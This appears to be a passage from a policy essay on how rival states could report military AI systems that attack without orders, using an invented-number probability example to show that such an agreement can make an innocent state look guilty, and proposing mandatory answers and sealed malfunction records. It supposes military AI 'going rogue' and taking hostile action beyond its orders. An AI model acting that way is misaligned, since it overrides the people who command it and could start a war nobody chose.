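Two rivals could promise to tell each other quickly whenever one of their military AI systems takes hostile action without orders. The RAND players wanted a way to find out whether an AI-run cyberattack was accidental or intentional, and a prompt report from the system's owner would be some evidence.

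Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state whose AI had gone rogue would report it within a day 70% of the time. A state that had ordered the attack would falsely report a rogue AI 20% of the time, and a framed state would never send a report, because it would have no fault to admit. With the original chances of 50% for an ordered attack, 30% for a rogue AI and 20% for a staged attack, a report would raise the chance of a rogue AI to 68% and practically rule out a staged attack.

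If the day passed without a report, the chance that a rogue AI was responsible would fall to 13%, and the chance that the catalyst had staged the attack would rise to 29%. The catalyst's disguise would be less convincing, but the chance that the rival government had ordered the attack would also rise, from 50% to 58%. An agreement meant to prevent war by mistake could therefore make an innocent government look more guilty because it had nothing to report.

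The two sides could avoid this by requiring any suspected state to answer, even if it has found no fault. By a fixed hour, it would have to give the number and positions of its boats, the orders in force that night and the checks still to be done. A guilty state could lie, but only by making specific claims that radar tracks or inspectors might disprove. The 1971 agreement does not require such an answer.

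Malfunction notices would also help a catalyst fake a malfunction. If a navy reports three in a year, a faked fourth is easier to believe, and spies who read the reports will learn how to make it convincing. The navy could reduce this risk by describing what its boats did but withholding the conditions that triggered the fault, and leaving a sealed record of them with a neutral body. After an attack, investigators could open the record and check whether those conditions had been present. A forger who had seen only the notice would have had to guess them.
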